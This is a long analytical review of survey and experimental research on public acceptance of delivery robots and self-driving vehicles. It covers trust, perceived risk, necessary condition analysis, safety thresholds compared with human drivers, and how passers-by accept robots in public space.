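| Trust and perceived risk | −0.633 | −0.628 | −0.725 |
| Perceived risk and intention | −0.502 | −0.476 | −0.644 |
| **Path coefficients** | | | |
| Trust to intention | 0.284 | 0.080 | Not in the model |
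| Trust to perceived risk | −0.638 | Not in the model | −0.779 |
| Perceived risk to intention | −0.089 | −0.121 | −0.098 |

In all three surveys, trust correlates more strongly with intention than perceived risk does. The path coefficients from trust to intention are much less consistent.

In the German model, trust had a direct effect of 0.284 and an effect through lower perceived risk of 0.057 (0.638 × 0.089), for a total of 0.341. About five-sixths of the effect of trust therefore did not come through perceived risk. The direct effect did not differ significantly between women (0.255) and men (0.312).

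The Hungarian model gives trust a total effect of only 0.779 × 0.098, or 0.076, even though trust has a higher correlation with intention than any other belief in that survey. This risk-only model allows no direct effect of trust on intention, so any that exists has to show up elsewhere, most likely in the coefficients for usefulness and support. Fitting the combined model to the Hungarian correlations instead gives direct coefficients of about 0.30 for trust and −0.06 for perceived risk, close to the German figures of 0.284 and −0.089. The two studies' results seem to differ mainly because their models include different paths, and much less because Hungarians and Germans think differently.

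Kenesei and colleagues conclude that a good opinion of the technology is not enough unless it also builds trust and thereby reduces perceived risk. In their estimates, however, this route plays a minor role. Usefulness has a direct effect of 0.571 on intention and an effect of about 0.07 through trust and perceived risk, which is roughly a tenth of the total. The survey may also not separate usefulness from trust well, since their correlation is 0.817, just below the maximum of 0.818 that the researchers' test allows for treating them as different beliefs.

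The American survey is harder to reconcile with the German one. Its 95 percent confidence interval for trust runs from about −0.04 to 0.20, which excludes the German estimate of 0.284. The choice of predictors can't explain the difference, because Kapser's thesis includes all the beliefs in the American model and still reports a direct coefficient of 0.248 for trust. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty.

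One possible reason is that the two teams measured trust differently. Saravanos and colleagues started with four statements and kept two. They dropped one because its link to the overall trust score was 0.698, below their cut-off of 0.7, and another because it overlapped too much with the rest. The German team used three statements, taken from a study of driverless cars, about whether the robots would be reliable and dependable and whether the respondent would trust them. Recruitment may also have contributed, since trust may matter more or less to people who do thousands of small online tasks than to the German public.

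### Whether trust lowers perceived risk or the reverse

All three models assume that perceived risk doesn't affect trust, but it's just as easy to imagine that it does. Somebody who sees a robot roll into a busy road may first think it is dangerous and then stop trusting it. Trust and risk would be correlated in the same way whichever came first, so a survey that measures both at the same time can't show the order.

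The German risk coefficient shrank from −0.173 to −0.089 in the reanalysis that added trust. How to interpret this change depends on whether perceived risk affects trust or trust affects perceived risk. If perceived risk lowers trust, part of its effect on intention passes through trust. Holding trust fixed excludes that part, so the better estimate would be closer to −0.173. If trust comes first, −0.173 includes some of the effects of low trust, and −0.089 is closer to the truth.

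Both processes probably occur. A customer who trusts a familiar company may see little danger in its robots, then trust the company less after witnessing a near miss. If both do occur, the best estimate would lie between the two figures, but reanalyzing the same questionnaires could not show where.

### What meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it can show whether a link holds across countries and technologies. Those on automated driving mostly cover cars and buses. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026) reports that, in these meta-analyses, trust and perceived risk repeatedly help to predict acceptance, along with usefulness, enjoyment, social influence and ease of use. The strength of these links varies with the region, the level of automation, people's age and whether they would own the vehicle.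 A single coefficient for "the effect of trust" would therefore hide these differences, and there is little reason to expect the figure for cars to apply to delivery robots.

Esmaili and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of trust, risk and acceptance in which the model fitted better without a direct path from perceived risk to intention. Removing a path can only improve measures of fit that penalise complexity, so the result means that the path added very little once trust was in the model. Esmaili and colleagues also mention two studies of driverless cars that included trust and found no significant link between perceived risk and intention. The small coefficients for risk in the German, American and Hungarian models are consistent with this.

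Perceived risk may still matter a great deal. If people distrust a vehicle because they consider it dangerous, an effect that began with perceived risk would appear in a meta-analysis of such models as an effect of trust. Pooling many surveys makes the estimates more precise, but it doesn't show which belief came first.

Saravanos's own model had strong explanatory power without any measure of trust or risk. It used answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about cars that drive themselves under certain conditions but need a driver ready to take over. Usefulness, social influence and enjoyment were the best predictors of intention to use these cars. Trust may still matter to drivers, because other beliefs that overlap with it can take its place in a model, as in the American survey.

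### Trust in the machine, its makers and the regulator

The German surveys deliberately measured trust only in the robot. Kapser reasoned that customers deal only with the robot, because there is no courier at the door. But a company still decides how fast the robot drives, how long to keep its camera footage and whether to refund a stolen meal. A customer can think the robot works perfectly and still distrust the company on these matters, and the German trust score doesn't measure that distrust.

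The Hungarian survey comes closer to measuring it, perhaps unintentionally. One of its trust statements, "I trust driverless cars to keep my best interests in mind", averaged 5.04 out of 7, while the statement that driverless cars can provide "a robust and safe mode of transport" averaged 4.41. A car can't consider anyone's interests, so respondents may have been thinking of the people who design and sell it. If so, they had more confidence in the makers' goodwill than in the car's safety.

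Ho and Cheung (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence, trust in engineers, and news media*, measured trust in AI and trust in engineers separately by surveying 1,002 adults in Singapore about pilotless passenger drones. Trust in the AI system directly predicted people's intention to use the drones, as did their attitude to the drones and their attention to news coverage. Trust in the engineers seems to affect this intention at least partly through attitude. According to a summary by the researchers' university, NTU's *Trust in engineers’ skills drives use of unmanned ‘flying cars’*, respondents who felt that the AI had been explained to them had more trust in the engineers' skills and a better attitude to the drones.

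This was a survey, so it doesn't prove that explaining the AI would make people more accepting of drones. People who already like drones may pay more attention to explanations. Drone passengers also risk their lives, so they have a much stronger reason to care about the engineers than someone waiting indoors for groceries.

There is less evidence on trust in regulators. Kenesei and colleagues describe a study of driverless vehicles by Pande and Taeihagh, who replaced trust in the technology with trust in governance and found that this also raised people's intention to use the vehicles. However, a study that measures only one kind of trust can't show whether people distinguish between different kinds. Someone who is generally trusting would give high ratings to the vehicle, the company and the government. To separate these kinds of trust, researchers would have to ask the same people about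 all three, and preferably include some who trust the robot but not its operator.

### Whether human support raises trust

Companies could easily publicise their remote workers if knowing about them made people trust the robots more. The Hungarian survey gives some indirect evidence on whether it does. Two of its three statements on facilitating conditions were about a specific person being available to help with the car, and the third was about a support system inside it.

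People who expected such support had more trust in the cars (path coefficient 0.187) and a higher intention to use them (0.257). Only usefulness had a larger effect on intention. The effect of support on intention through trust and perceived risk was 0.014, so on these estimates people value support mostly for other reasons. However, the model assumes that trust affects intention only through perceived risk, and the figure would be larger if trust also had a direct effect.

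In Kapser's thesis and the American survey, facilitating conditions had no significant effect on the intention to use delivery robots. The contrast may come from the questions, because facilitating conditions normally include resources that nearly everyone in an online survey has, such as a suitable phone. It may also come from the technology, because a passenger whose driverless car breaks down on a motorway needs help more urgently than a customer who can reorder a meal if the robot gets stuck.

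The person in the Hungarian questions also helps the user, whereas a remote supervisor may be there to stop the robot from hitting a pedestrian. People could welcome help but find supervision alarming, since it suggests that the robot can't be left alone. An experiment could separate these reactions by telling randomly chosen groups that a remote worker watches the robot, that a phone number on its side reaches a person, or that the operator pays for any damage. The promise to pay is worth testing separately because it could make customers more willing to rely on a robot without making a crash seem less likely. Saravanos cites an early survey covering 109 countries in which legal liability was among people's persistent concerns about automated driving.

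## Whether people require a minimum level of trust or safety

The path coefficients for trust and perceived risk describe a gradual trade-off, in which slightly more trust goes with a slightly higher intention to use delivery robots. But some people may have a trust threshold, a level of trust below which they refuse to use a robot however cheap or convenient it is. If most customers had such a threshold, an operator they distrusted would gain little by cutting its delivery fee.

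A Chinese survey put the minimum at 2.192 on a five-point scale, but there are good reasons to doubt that number. Experiments on driverless cars give better evidence on the related question of how safe a machine has to be before people accept it. In most of these experiments, acceptance rises gradually with safety, although it may rise faster around the safety level of human drivers.

### Why a straight-line model cannot find a threshold

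In a linear model, a high score on one belief can always make up for a low score on another. In the American survey of delivery robots, trust had a coefficient of 0.080 and performance expectancy, or perceived usefulness, had a coefficient of 0.388. Someone whose trust is one standard deviation below average therefore has the same predicted intention as an average respondent if they rate the robots' usefulness about 0.2 standard deviations higher. For someone three standard deviations below average in trust, the difference needed is about 0.6. The model assumes this trade-off holds at every level of trust, which rules out a minimum in advance.

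The data could still contain a threshold. Suppose everyone who rates their trust below 3 refuses to use the robots, while people above 3 range from reluctant to eager. Average intention to use them would be higher among people with more trust, so the best-fitting line would slope upwards, just as it would if the relationship were gradual. In *Chapter 1 Summary of NCA*, ERIM, the management research institute of Erasmus University Rotterdam, gives this inability to distinguish a threshold from a gradual relationship as the main reason for developing a separate method.

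To test whether people require a minimum level of trust, researchers need to survey people who distrust the robots but like everything else about them. If none of a hundred such people wanted to use the robots, distrust would probably be the reason. If 20 wanted to, no minimum would apply to everyone. Few surveys include many such people, because those who distrust the robots usually expect little benefit from them too.

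Averages can hide thresholds that differ between people. If three customers need trust scores of 2, 3 and 4, the share of willing customers rises gradually with trust even though each person has a sharp threshold. Researchers can detect these individual thresholds only by asking the same person about several levels of trust or safety.

### How necessary condition analysis works

Necessary condition analysis looks for the minimum level of one variable, such as trust, that is present whenever another, such as willingness to use delivery robots, is high. It examines the people most willing to use the robots at each level of trust, rather than the average relationship. The following example uses invented scores from 1 to 5 for eight people.

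| Respondent | Trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 5 |
| G | 4 | 1 |
| H | 5 | 3 |

The procedure, as described in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Get started with NCA*, goes like this:

1. Plot each person as a dot, with trust on the horizontal axis and intention on the vertical axis.
2. Check the upper left corner, where people with low trust and high intention would be. It is empty here, because nobody with a trust score below 3 has an intention of 4 or 5.
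3. Draw the ceiling line along the edge of the empty space. It starts at A and climbs like a staircase through C, E and F. When scores can take many values, researchers often smooth the staircase into a straight line, which may leave a few people above it.
4. Measure the empty space. The area above the staircase is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the whole area in which scores could fall is 4 × 4 = 16. The effect size is 6 ÷ 16, or 0.375, which counts as large.
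5. Read off the minimum. An intention of 4 requires a trust score of at least 3, and an intention of 5 requires at least 4.

Researchers also test whether the corner could be empty by chance. They shuffle the intention scores among respondents thousands of times and count how often the empty space is at least as large as in the real data.

A regression would make trust look unimportant in this example. Its correlation with intention is only 0.31, so it explains about 10 percent of the variance. The correlation is low mainly because G trusts the robots but doesn't want to use them, which shows that trust alone is not enough. Still, nobody in this group is keen to use the robots without trusting them.

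The minimum level of trust depends on the level of intention the researcher chooses, so it means little unless that level is also given. In the university's example, which compares 28 countries, a country must be at least 11 percent of the way up the observed range of individualism to get 40 percent of the way up the range of innovation scores. To reach the top of the innovation range, it must be about 90 percent of the way up the individualism range.

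An empty corner can also appear without a threshold. In the German survey, trust and intention had a correlation of 0.776. If that relationship were perfectly gradual and the scores followed a bell curve, about 33 of the 501 respondents would have trust scores at least 1.5 standard deviations below average. The chance that any of them had an intention of 5 or more out of 7 would be under one in ten, so the corner would very likely be empty. The empty space would also be significant in the shuffling test, because shuffling destroys the correlation as well as any threshold.

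For this reason the method also requires a theory of why the condition is necessary. Slides from ERIM's *NCA Paper Development Workshop 2023* recommend a thought experiment about whether the outcome would disappear if the condition did. For delivery robots, the answer may depend on what is being delivered. A student might let a robot they barely trust bring a cheap lunch, since the worst likely result for them is losing the meal, but refuse to let it bring their medicine.

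### The minimum found in Jiangsu

*Understanding Consumers’ Adoption Behavior of Driverless Delivery Vehicles* (2025) applied this method to 579 people in Jiangsu, China. They answered an online questionnaire between November 2023 and January 2024, and the researchers encouraged them to share the link. The researchers added trust and perceived complexity to Davis's original technology acceptance model, and concluded that all five beliefs in their model were necessary for a high intention to use delivery robots.

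| Belief | Minimum for high intention (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 2.258 |
| Trust | 2.192 |
| Attitude | 2.120 |
| Perceived complexity | 1.997 |
| Perceived ease of use | 1.986 |

Even if the trust threshold of 2.192 is accurate, it is low. The midpoint of the scale is 3, and the trust score is the average of responses to five statements. Someone who disagreed with four of them and was neutral about the fifth would score 2.2, just above the threshold. On this evidence, people can be keen to use delivery robots while mostly distrusting them, which is nearly the opposite of what "trust is a necessary condition" suggests.

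The label "high" intention is also generous, because the researchers set the cut-off at the 30th percentile, a level that about 70 percent of respondents reach. A stricter cut-off, such as the top tenth of the sample, would have either left the minimum unchanged or raised it, because the ceiling line never slopes down.

A more serious problem is that the questions overlap. One of the five statements in the intention scale is "I trust driverless delivery vehicles to accurately deliver my packages". A respondent who answers 1 to this statement can't average more than 4.2 on intention, even with the maximum score on the other four. The design of the scale therefore leaves part of the upper left corner empty. Another intention statement, about improving the efficiency of delivery services, appears word for word in the attitude scale.

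This overlap probably helps explain why the model accounts for 90.7 percent of the variance in intention, compared with 76 percent in the German survey and 69.6 percent in the American one. The respondents seem to have given much the same answer to every question. The five minimums, which are all within 0.28 points of one another, also fit this explanation.

The published statistics also contradict one another. Ease of use, trust and complexity explain 90.5 percent of the variance in usefulness. The variance inflation factor, a common measure of overlap between variables, is 1 divided by the unexplained share of the variance, so for usefulness it should be at least 1 ÷ 0.095, or about 10.5, but the researchers report that every variance inflation factor is below 3. The article also contains an unfilled placeholder where the number of factors should be, and it dates a validation of the results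 to October 2023, a month before the survey began.

The strangest result is for complexity, which the researchers expected to discourage people. The complexity statements are about finding the technology confusing and feeling overwhelmed by it, yet a high intention to use the robots supposedly requires a complexity score of at least 1.997. Taken literally, this means that people won't use a delivery robot unless they find it at least slightly confusing.

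The apparent minimum for complexity may have arisen because many respondents agreed with whatever they read, so those who were keen on the robots also agreed that the robots were complicated. Alternatively, the researchers may have reversed the complexity scores without saying so, in which case the minimum would really be a maximum of about 4. If they did not reverse the scores, they tested the wrong corner of the plot. If acceptance requires low complexity, the upper right corner should be empty, because people who find the robots complicated but still want them would be there. The method's online handbook notes in *Chapter 4 Data analysis* that researchers can test any of the four corners.

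The Jiangsu survey shows that few people combined low trust ratings with high intention ratings, but this is weak evidence that distrust stops anyone from ordering. A better test would offer people who distrust the robots increasingly large discounts on delivery. If many of them ordered once delivery was free, this would suggest that a discount can outweigh distrust and that the level of trust they reported was not too low for them to use the robots.

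### How much safer driverless cars have to be

Safety is easier to study than trust in one respect, because researchers can state an accident rate exactly and vary it. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, did this with 499 people in Tianjin, China. They randomly assigned about half to answer questions about driverless cars and the rest to answer the same questions about human drivers. The participants were a convenience sample, according to a Society for Risk Analysis summary, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018).

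Their method has four steps:

1. Respondents read a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The rates range from one in 1,000 to one in ten million.
2. They rate each one as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers count the last two answers as acceptance.
3. For each type of vehicle, the researchers fit a line that relates the percentage who accept a death rate to the logarithm of that rate.
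4. They choose a percentage, read off the death rate at which each line reaches it, and divide the rate for human drivers by the rate for driverless cars.

The line has the form A = a − b × log₁₀(r), where A is the percentage of people who accept the risk, r is the death rate, and a and b are numbers estimated from the answers. Every tenfold cut in deaths raises acceptance by b percentage points. As an invented example, suppose b is 20 and acceptance is 13 percentage points lower for driverless cars than for human drivers at any given death rate. To close that gap, driverless cars would have to be 10^(13/20), or about 4.5, times as safe. When acceptance responds slowly to safety, driverless cars may therefore have to be many times as safe to close even a fairly small gap in acceptance.

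Liu, Yang and Xu found that the same share of people accepted driverless cars as human drivers only if the cars were four to five times as safe, meaning 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths. They call this level "tolerable". Half of the respondents accepted driverless cars only at a far stricter level, "broadly acceptable", where deaths were about 350 times rarer than on the world's roads at the time.

Acceptance rises gradually with safety, so neither figure marks a point at which it suddenly appears. "Four to five times" is the distance between two sloping lines, and the stricter figure results from the researchers' choice of 50 percent acceptance as the standard. The required improvement would have been smaller if they had chosen 30 percent.

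The demand for a hundredfold improvement also applies to human drivers. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent, 2020) reanalysed the Tianjin answers and found that half of the people asked about human drivers accepted only about two deaths per million people a year. China's actual rate was about 188 per million, roughly 90 times higher, and the respondents used the roads every day despite that risk. Their answers may reflect how few deaths they think there should be, or how hard it is to judge very small probabilities, but the answers don't predict what risk people will tolerate.

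The ratio between the two vehicles is more informative, because both groups answered the same kind of question. Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and extended the analysis to injuries and property damage. Averaged over acceptance rates from 30 to 80 percent, driverless cars had to be safer than human drivers by these multiples:

| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
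|---|---|---|
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Only the Korean result for deaths is a replication, because the Chinese one comes from the original Tianjin data. The replication is reasonably close, though 5.5 is above the "four to five" that the researchers quote for both countries. People asked for the largest improvement where the harm was death.

### Equal safety, lower trust

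Liu, Wang and Vincent then tested why people hold machines to a higher standard. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine riding in a taxi with a human driver or in a self-driving one. Both taxis were described as being as safe as the average human driver. On a scale from 1 to 10, the students' average trust rating was 6.4 for the human driver and 5.4 for the self-driving car. They also found the risk less acceptable in the self-driving car (4.7 against 5.4) and felt much more fear and dread.

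Lower trust statistically accounted for most of the difference in how acceptable the risk was, while fear and dread did not. But when the researchers asked 273 Korean students whether they would take the ride, willingness was 1.5 points lower for the self-driving taxi, and fear and dread accounted for about three times as much of that difference as trust did. So people may judge a risk acceptable and still be too afraid to ride.

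The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself. The researchers randomly assigned the type of driver, so the type of driver must have caused the lower ratings. But they measured trust and risk acceptance in the same short questionnaire, so common method bias may have made the link between the two look stronger than it is.

In a final study, 120 Koreans rated a self-driving taxi described as five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk about as acceptable as earlier students had found that of a human-driven taxi (4.61 against 4.62), and they trusted it about as much. Liu, Wang and Vincent take this as support for their ratio of four to five, but they tested no level between equal safety and fivefold safety, so a taxi twice as safe might have been rated nearly as highly. They also reused the students' ratings of the human-driven taxi,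 so participants were not randomly assigned to the two taxis.

The study suggests that low trust is not fixed and that higher stated safety can raise it. The self-driving taxi scored 5.1 for trust when described as equally safe as a human driver, and 6.0 when described as five times as safe. Fear responded less to the safety figures and remained well above the level for the human driver.

### Why the demands are so high

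In three studies, *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) asked a total of 4,566 Americans to show on a slider how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11 percent would ride in a driverless car that avoided 10 percent of the average driver's accidents, and the share rose slowly as the car became safer.

The answers can't show whether everyone has a threshold, because the question was worded as if everyone does. But they do show that any thresholds people have differ widely. In the second study, 19 of the 449 people asked about driverless cars said they would ride in one that was among the least safe drivers in the country. Only one person said the same about a human driver.

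Shariff and colleagues give two explanations for people's high safety demands. One is that most people think they drive better than average. In the first study, the median respondent believed that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. To that person, a car that avoids 10 percent of accidents seems much less safe than their own driving. The other explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine that performs at least as well as a human. In the third study, people on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of American drivers, and a driverless car to be safer than 79 percent.

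People with a higher opinion of their own driving demanded more from driverless cars. But when the researchers told a random half of the third study's participants that most people overrate themselves, those participants lowered their ratings of their own driving by about 12 percentile points and accepted less safe human drivers, while their demands on driverless cars did not change significantly. This was not the result the researchers had expected.

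This casts doubt on overconfidence as a cause of the high demands on machines. Some people may give higher ratings on every slider, which would link the two answers without either belief causing the other. Algorithm aversion has better support, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the human driver or the machine and found the gap in all three studies, although the term describes that gap more than it explains it.

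Shariff and colleagues also warn that advertising safety can backfire, because people react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. They describe an experiment in which participants chose between a vaccine that failed 2 percent of the time and one that failed 1 percent of the time but had a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. Participants preferred the first, although its total risk was almost twice as high. A company that promises near-perfect safety may therefore face a harsher reaction to its first serious accident.

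### Newer studies that find smaller demands

Later research suggests that modest safety gains can win a lot of support. In December 2024 the British consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK whether they would use an automated vehicle at different levels of safety. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports the results:

| Safety compared with a careful and competent human driver | Would use it |
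|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| Equally safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

Over half would use a vehicle only slightly safer than a careful and competent driver, which is hard to reconcile with a general demand for a fourfold improvement. However, many people would consider a careful and competent driver a higher standard than the average driver.

The largest change is at the bottom of the table, where willingness rises by 33 points between "slightly less safe" and "equally safe". It rises another 20 points between "equally safe" and "slightly safer". This is the closest any of these results comes to a threshold shared by much of the public. The wording may partly explain it, since few people would tick a box saying they would use something described as less safe.

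In a second survey, in February 2025, DG Cities asked people whether they would support the widespread introduction of the vehicles. Support was almost twice as high with a 10 percent cut in deaths and serious injuries as with no change, according to Suraci. Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases* reports that even a 5 percent cut raised support from under half to nearly three-quarters. The contrast with the 11 percent in the American study may be partly because agreeing that others may use a vehicle is easier than riding in it.

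In *Changes in Traffic Jams and Injuries Impact on Acceptability of Automated Vehicles*, Egner (2024) asked respondents to rate scenarios in which driverless trucks replaced human drivers and changed injuries and traffic jams by random amounts, from eliminating them to doubling them. A logarithmic curve centred on today's level explained 46 percent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 38 percent for a straight line. On this curve, the first 5 percent of change in injuries matters as much as the next 30 percentage points. Acceptance dropped sharply once harm rose above today's level, but it was also sensitive to small improvements.

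Egner's data can't show how many people would refuse driverless trucks no matter how safe they were, because Egner removed 116 of the 447 respondents for giving the same answer to every scenario. Some were surely clicking through without reading, but a person who rejects driverless trucks on principle would also give the same answer each time.

Many people may refuse to use autonomous vehicles however safe they are. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults in October 2025, 59 percent said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi in any situation, and 85 percent would choose a human driver if cost and convenience were equal. Yet three-quarters of the DG Cities sample said they would use a vehicle that was much safer than a good driver. The results probably differ because YouGov did not specify a level of safety, so respondents had to imagine one. People who appear to refuse absolutely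 may therefore be more willing to ride when a survey tells them the vehicle is safe, though in practice they can never be certain of that.

People may also have no numerical safety threshold in mind until somebody asks for one. The British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most participants rejected the average human driver as a standard for automated vehicles. They accepted "careful and competent" driving, the legal benchmark in Great Britain, once they understood that it meant better than average. But they described good driving as anticipating hazards and being considerate, and rarely in terms of casualties.

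Few people know the casualty figures. DG Cities asked respondents to guess how many people died or suffered serious injuries on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, but the true figure was 29,711. Someone who believes the lower number and wants driverless cars to halve it is in effect asking for cars about five times as safe as today's drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu avoided this problem by giving respondents the real statistics first.

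*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that researchers usually ask how risky the machines seem but seldom ask how risky people find the human drivers around them. People who want robots to be "safer than humans" could therefore require different levels of safety from identical robots in two towns if one town has worse drivers.

### Whether the car figures apply to delivery robots

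The German, American, Iranian, Singaporean and Jiangsu surveys of delivery robots did not test how responses changed with different stated accident rates. Such an experiment may exist, but the multiples above all come from studies of cars and taxis, and Egner's curve comes from trucks, so they are a doubtful guide to how safe people would require a pavement robot to be.

The most obvious difference between delivery robots and cars is how much harm a collision can do. A 50-kilogram robot moving at walking pace, 6 kilometres per hour, has about one two-thousandth of the kinetic energy of a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres per hour. At 13 miles per hour, the top speed of Coco's newest robot, a robot of the same weight would have about 12 times as much energy as at walking pace, but still far less than the car. Serious injuries are possible, because a robot can trip an elderly pedestrian or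 force a wheelchair user into the road. However, the multiples for injury and property damage, from 2.4 to 4.0, seem more relevant than those for death.

Customers also don't ride in a delivery robot. Much of the reluctance to take a self-driving taxi came from fear of being inside it, which doesn't apply to someone waiting at home for groceries. Customers don't hand over any driving either, so a high opinion of their own driving should matter less. Both differences suggest that customers would require less trust or safety for a delivery robot than for a self-driving car. This reasoning doesn't extend to pedestrians, who take on some of the risk without receiving a delivery.

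It is also unclear what "as safe as a human" would mean for a delivery robot. A driverless car replaces a driver, whose accident rate is known, but a delivery robot might replace a van, a courier on a motorcycle or the customer's own walk to the shop, and these differ greatly in how many people they injure. An experiment would have to name the alternative and state injury rates for it and the robot, perhaps per million deliveries.

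The car figures fit the Chinese delivery vans better, because a crash on the road can more easily kill someone and the human-driven van is an obvious comparison. But the customer is not on board, so the vans are more like Egner's trucks than like taxis.

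## Acceptance by passers-by who never ordered a delivery

Most people who meet a delivery robot probably never order from one. Kannan, Lee and Min (2021), in *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots*, surveyed 152 people, mostly from a university where robots deliver food on campus. Of the 125 who had come across the robots, only 25 had used one for a delivery. The other 100 had encountered them only as bystanders.

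A technology acceptance survey would ask people whether they intended to order a delivery, but their answers wouldn't show whether they minded sharing the pavement with the robots. Researchers who interviewed pedestrians found some who enjoyed seeing a robot roll past but never wanted a delivery from it, and others who wanted the deliveries but dreaded meeting the robots.

### Existence acceptance

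Abrams, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models* that these models cannot explain unplanned encounters. The models predict planned use from beliefs about usefulness and ease of use. A pedestrian who finds a robot in the way has no plan to use it, so ease of use doesn't apply, and the benefit goes to whoever ordered the food. The pedestrian's attitude may still matter to the operator, because a robot can get down a crowded pavement only if people let it through. Abrams and colleagues suggest that acceptance could help robots to navigate safely.

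They therefore proposed the concept of existence acceptance, which is agreement that a robot may be present in a shared space, whether or not one uses it. Dobrosovestnova (2025), in *Inconsequential Encounters*, a doctoral thesis on Starship's robots, describes it as a passive approval that depends on three groups of factors:

- Social-emotional factors are the impressions and feelings that a robot provokes, such as warmth, discomfort, joy or anger.
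- Societal-functional factors include how useful the robot seems to people in general, whether others approve of it, and how much experience a person has with robots.
- Expected-interactional factors concern the encounter itself, such as whether a person trusts the robot or expects it to threaten them physically.

Usefulness in this model differs from UTAUT2's performance expectancy, which is about the benefit to the respondent. A person who would never order a delivery can still think the robots help a neighbour who can't get to the shops.

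Abrams and colleagues explored the model in an online study of 185 people. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) reports that general usefulness and interest in the robot correlated strongly with acceptance, while experience with robots had no direct link to it. The correlation with usefulness may mean that people care about benefits to others, although people who like robots would also tend to call them useful. The result for experience is weaker evidence, because a sample of 185 can easily miss a correlation below about 0.15.

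### A test in Germany and Japan

Zeng and colleagues adapted the model for a survey of 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan. Respondents saw a still picture of a cleaning robot about a metre long and a metre tall, and read a description of meeting it in public. They then answered one question about existence acceptance, rating from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely) whether they would accept such robots in their city.

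| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Average existence acceptance (1 to 7) | 5.74 | 5.44 |
| Average physical threat (1 to 7) | 2.52 | 3.27 |
| Direct positive effects on acceptance | Usefulness 0.25, interest 0.25, social norms 0.24 | Trust 0.31, social norms 0.24, surprise 0.16 |
| Direct negative effects on acceptance | Anger −0.18 | Fear −0.25 |

The German average is far above the 3.90 that Kapser and Abdelrahman found for the intention to use delivery robots. The surveys covered different robots and were several years apart, so the gap proves little, but people may well tolerate many robots they wouldn't use. Passers-by may accept delivery robots less than cleaning robots, because a clean street benefits everyone who walks there and most of them get nothing from a delivery.

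Physical threat had no direct effect on acceptance in either country, but it had a negative indirect effect in Germany. When indirect effects were included, trust and social norms had the largest positive effects in both countries, so trust seems to matter to people who will never use the robot as well as to customers. Anger is a newer element that covers cases UTAUT2's predictors miss, such as a pedestrian who considers the robot safe and useful but resents having to walk around it.

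Zeng and colleagues used an algorithm to infer the order of the factors from statistical patterns in the answers, instead of specifying the links between them in advance. The method assumes that no unmeasured factor influences several answers at once, and a general dislike of robots would break that assumption. They also required acceptance to come last, so they could not have found that people first accept a robot and then come to trust it.

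The national differences also need caution, because the results include an effect only if the algorithm found it in more than half of 5,000 resamples of the data. A factor found in 51 percent of the German resamples and 49 percent of the Japanese ones would therefore appear to matter only in Germany.

### Whether questions about risk to the user can help

The German and American surveys measure perceived risk with statements about the danger of using delivery robots. A customer who finds the robots too dangerous can stop ordering, but a bystander who never orders still meets just as many of them, because they are delivering other people's orders. Low intention to use the robots is therefore a poor measure of bystanders' objections, and an operator can't tell from it that people on the route are unhappy.

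The risk questions may still capture part of the problem, since some German respondents were probably thinking of pedestrians when they rated the vehicle's driving. But respondents might not count a blocked path as a risk. Having to turn back because a robot is blocking a narrow pavement takes extra time and effort, even if nobody is in danger.

Researchers could fix much of this by changing the questions. They could ask respondents whether delivery robots would endanger them or get in their way even if they never ordered anything. They could also state how many robots would pass in an hour, since one robot a day is a very different proposal from one a minute.

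### Supporters who would not order

*Identity and Community Matter(s)* (Dobrosovestnova, Vetter and Weiss, 2024) analysed 20 interviews with passers-by and vendors who had encountered Starship robots where they lived or worked. Dobrosovestnova's thesis covers the same research, but its breakdown adds up to 21: twelve passers-by and six vendors in Tallinn, and three passers-by in Cambridge, England. She approached seven of the passers-by on the street after watching them interact with a robot, and found the others through contacts.

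Most interviewees did not see themselves as customers. They thought the robots were slow, held too little for a weekly shop and couldn't reach every address. One vendor had heard of a robot taking 45 minutes to reach a place five minutes away on foot. But the interviewees assumed somebody needed the robots, perhaps an older or disabled person, and many enjoyed seeing them. A UTAUT2 survey would have recorded their low intention to use the robots but not this goodwill.

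Some of the goodwill came from people's sense of identity. Interviewees in Tallinn were proud of Estonia's technology industry and saw the robots as part of it, while those in Cambridge thought the robots suited a university town. Dobrosovestnova suggests adding identity to the existence acceptance model. If she is right, an operator can't count on the same welcome in a city with no connection to the company or to technology.

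Several interviewees were happy with the current number of robots but did not want many more. One spoke of a "critical line" beyond which people would no longer feel safe, and another compared the robots to electric scooters, which had become a hazard as their numbers grew. A man told Dobrosovestnova that he had wanted to drive over the first robot he saw crossing the road. On reflection, he objected less to the robot than to a private company cluttering public space, a concern that more reliable navigation would not address.

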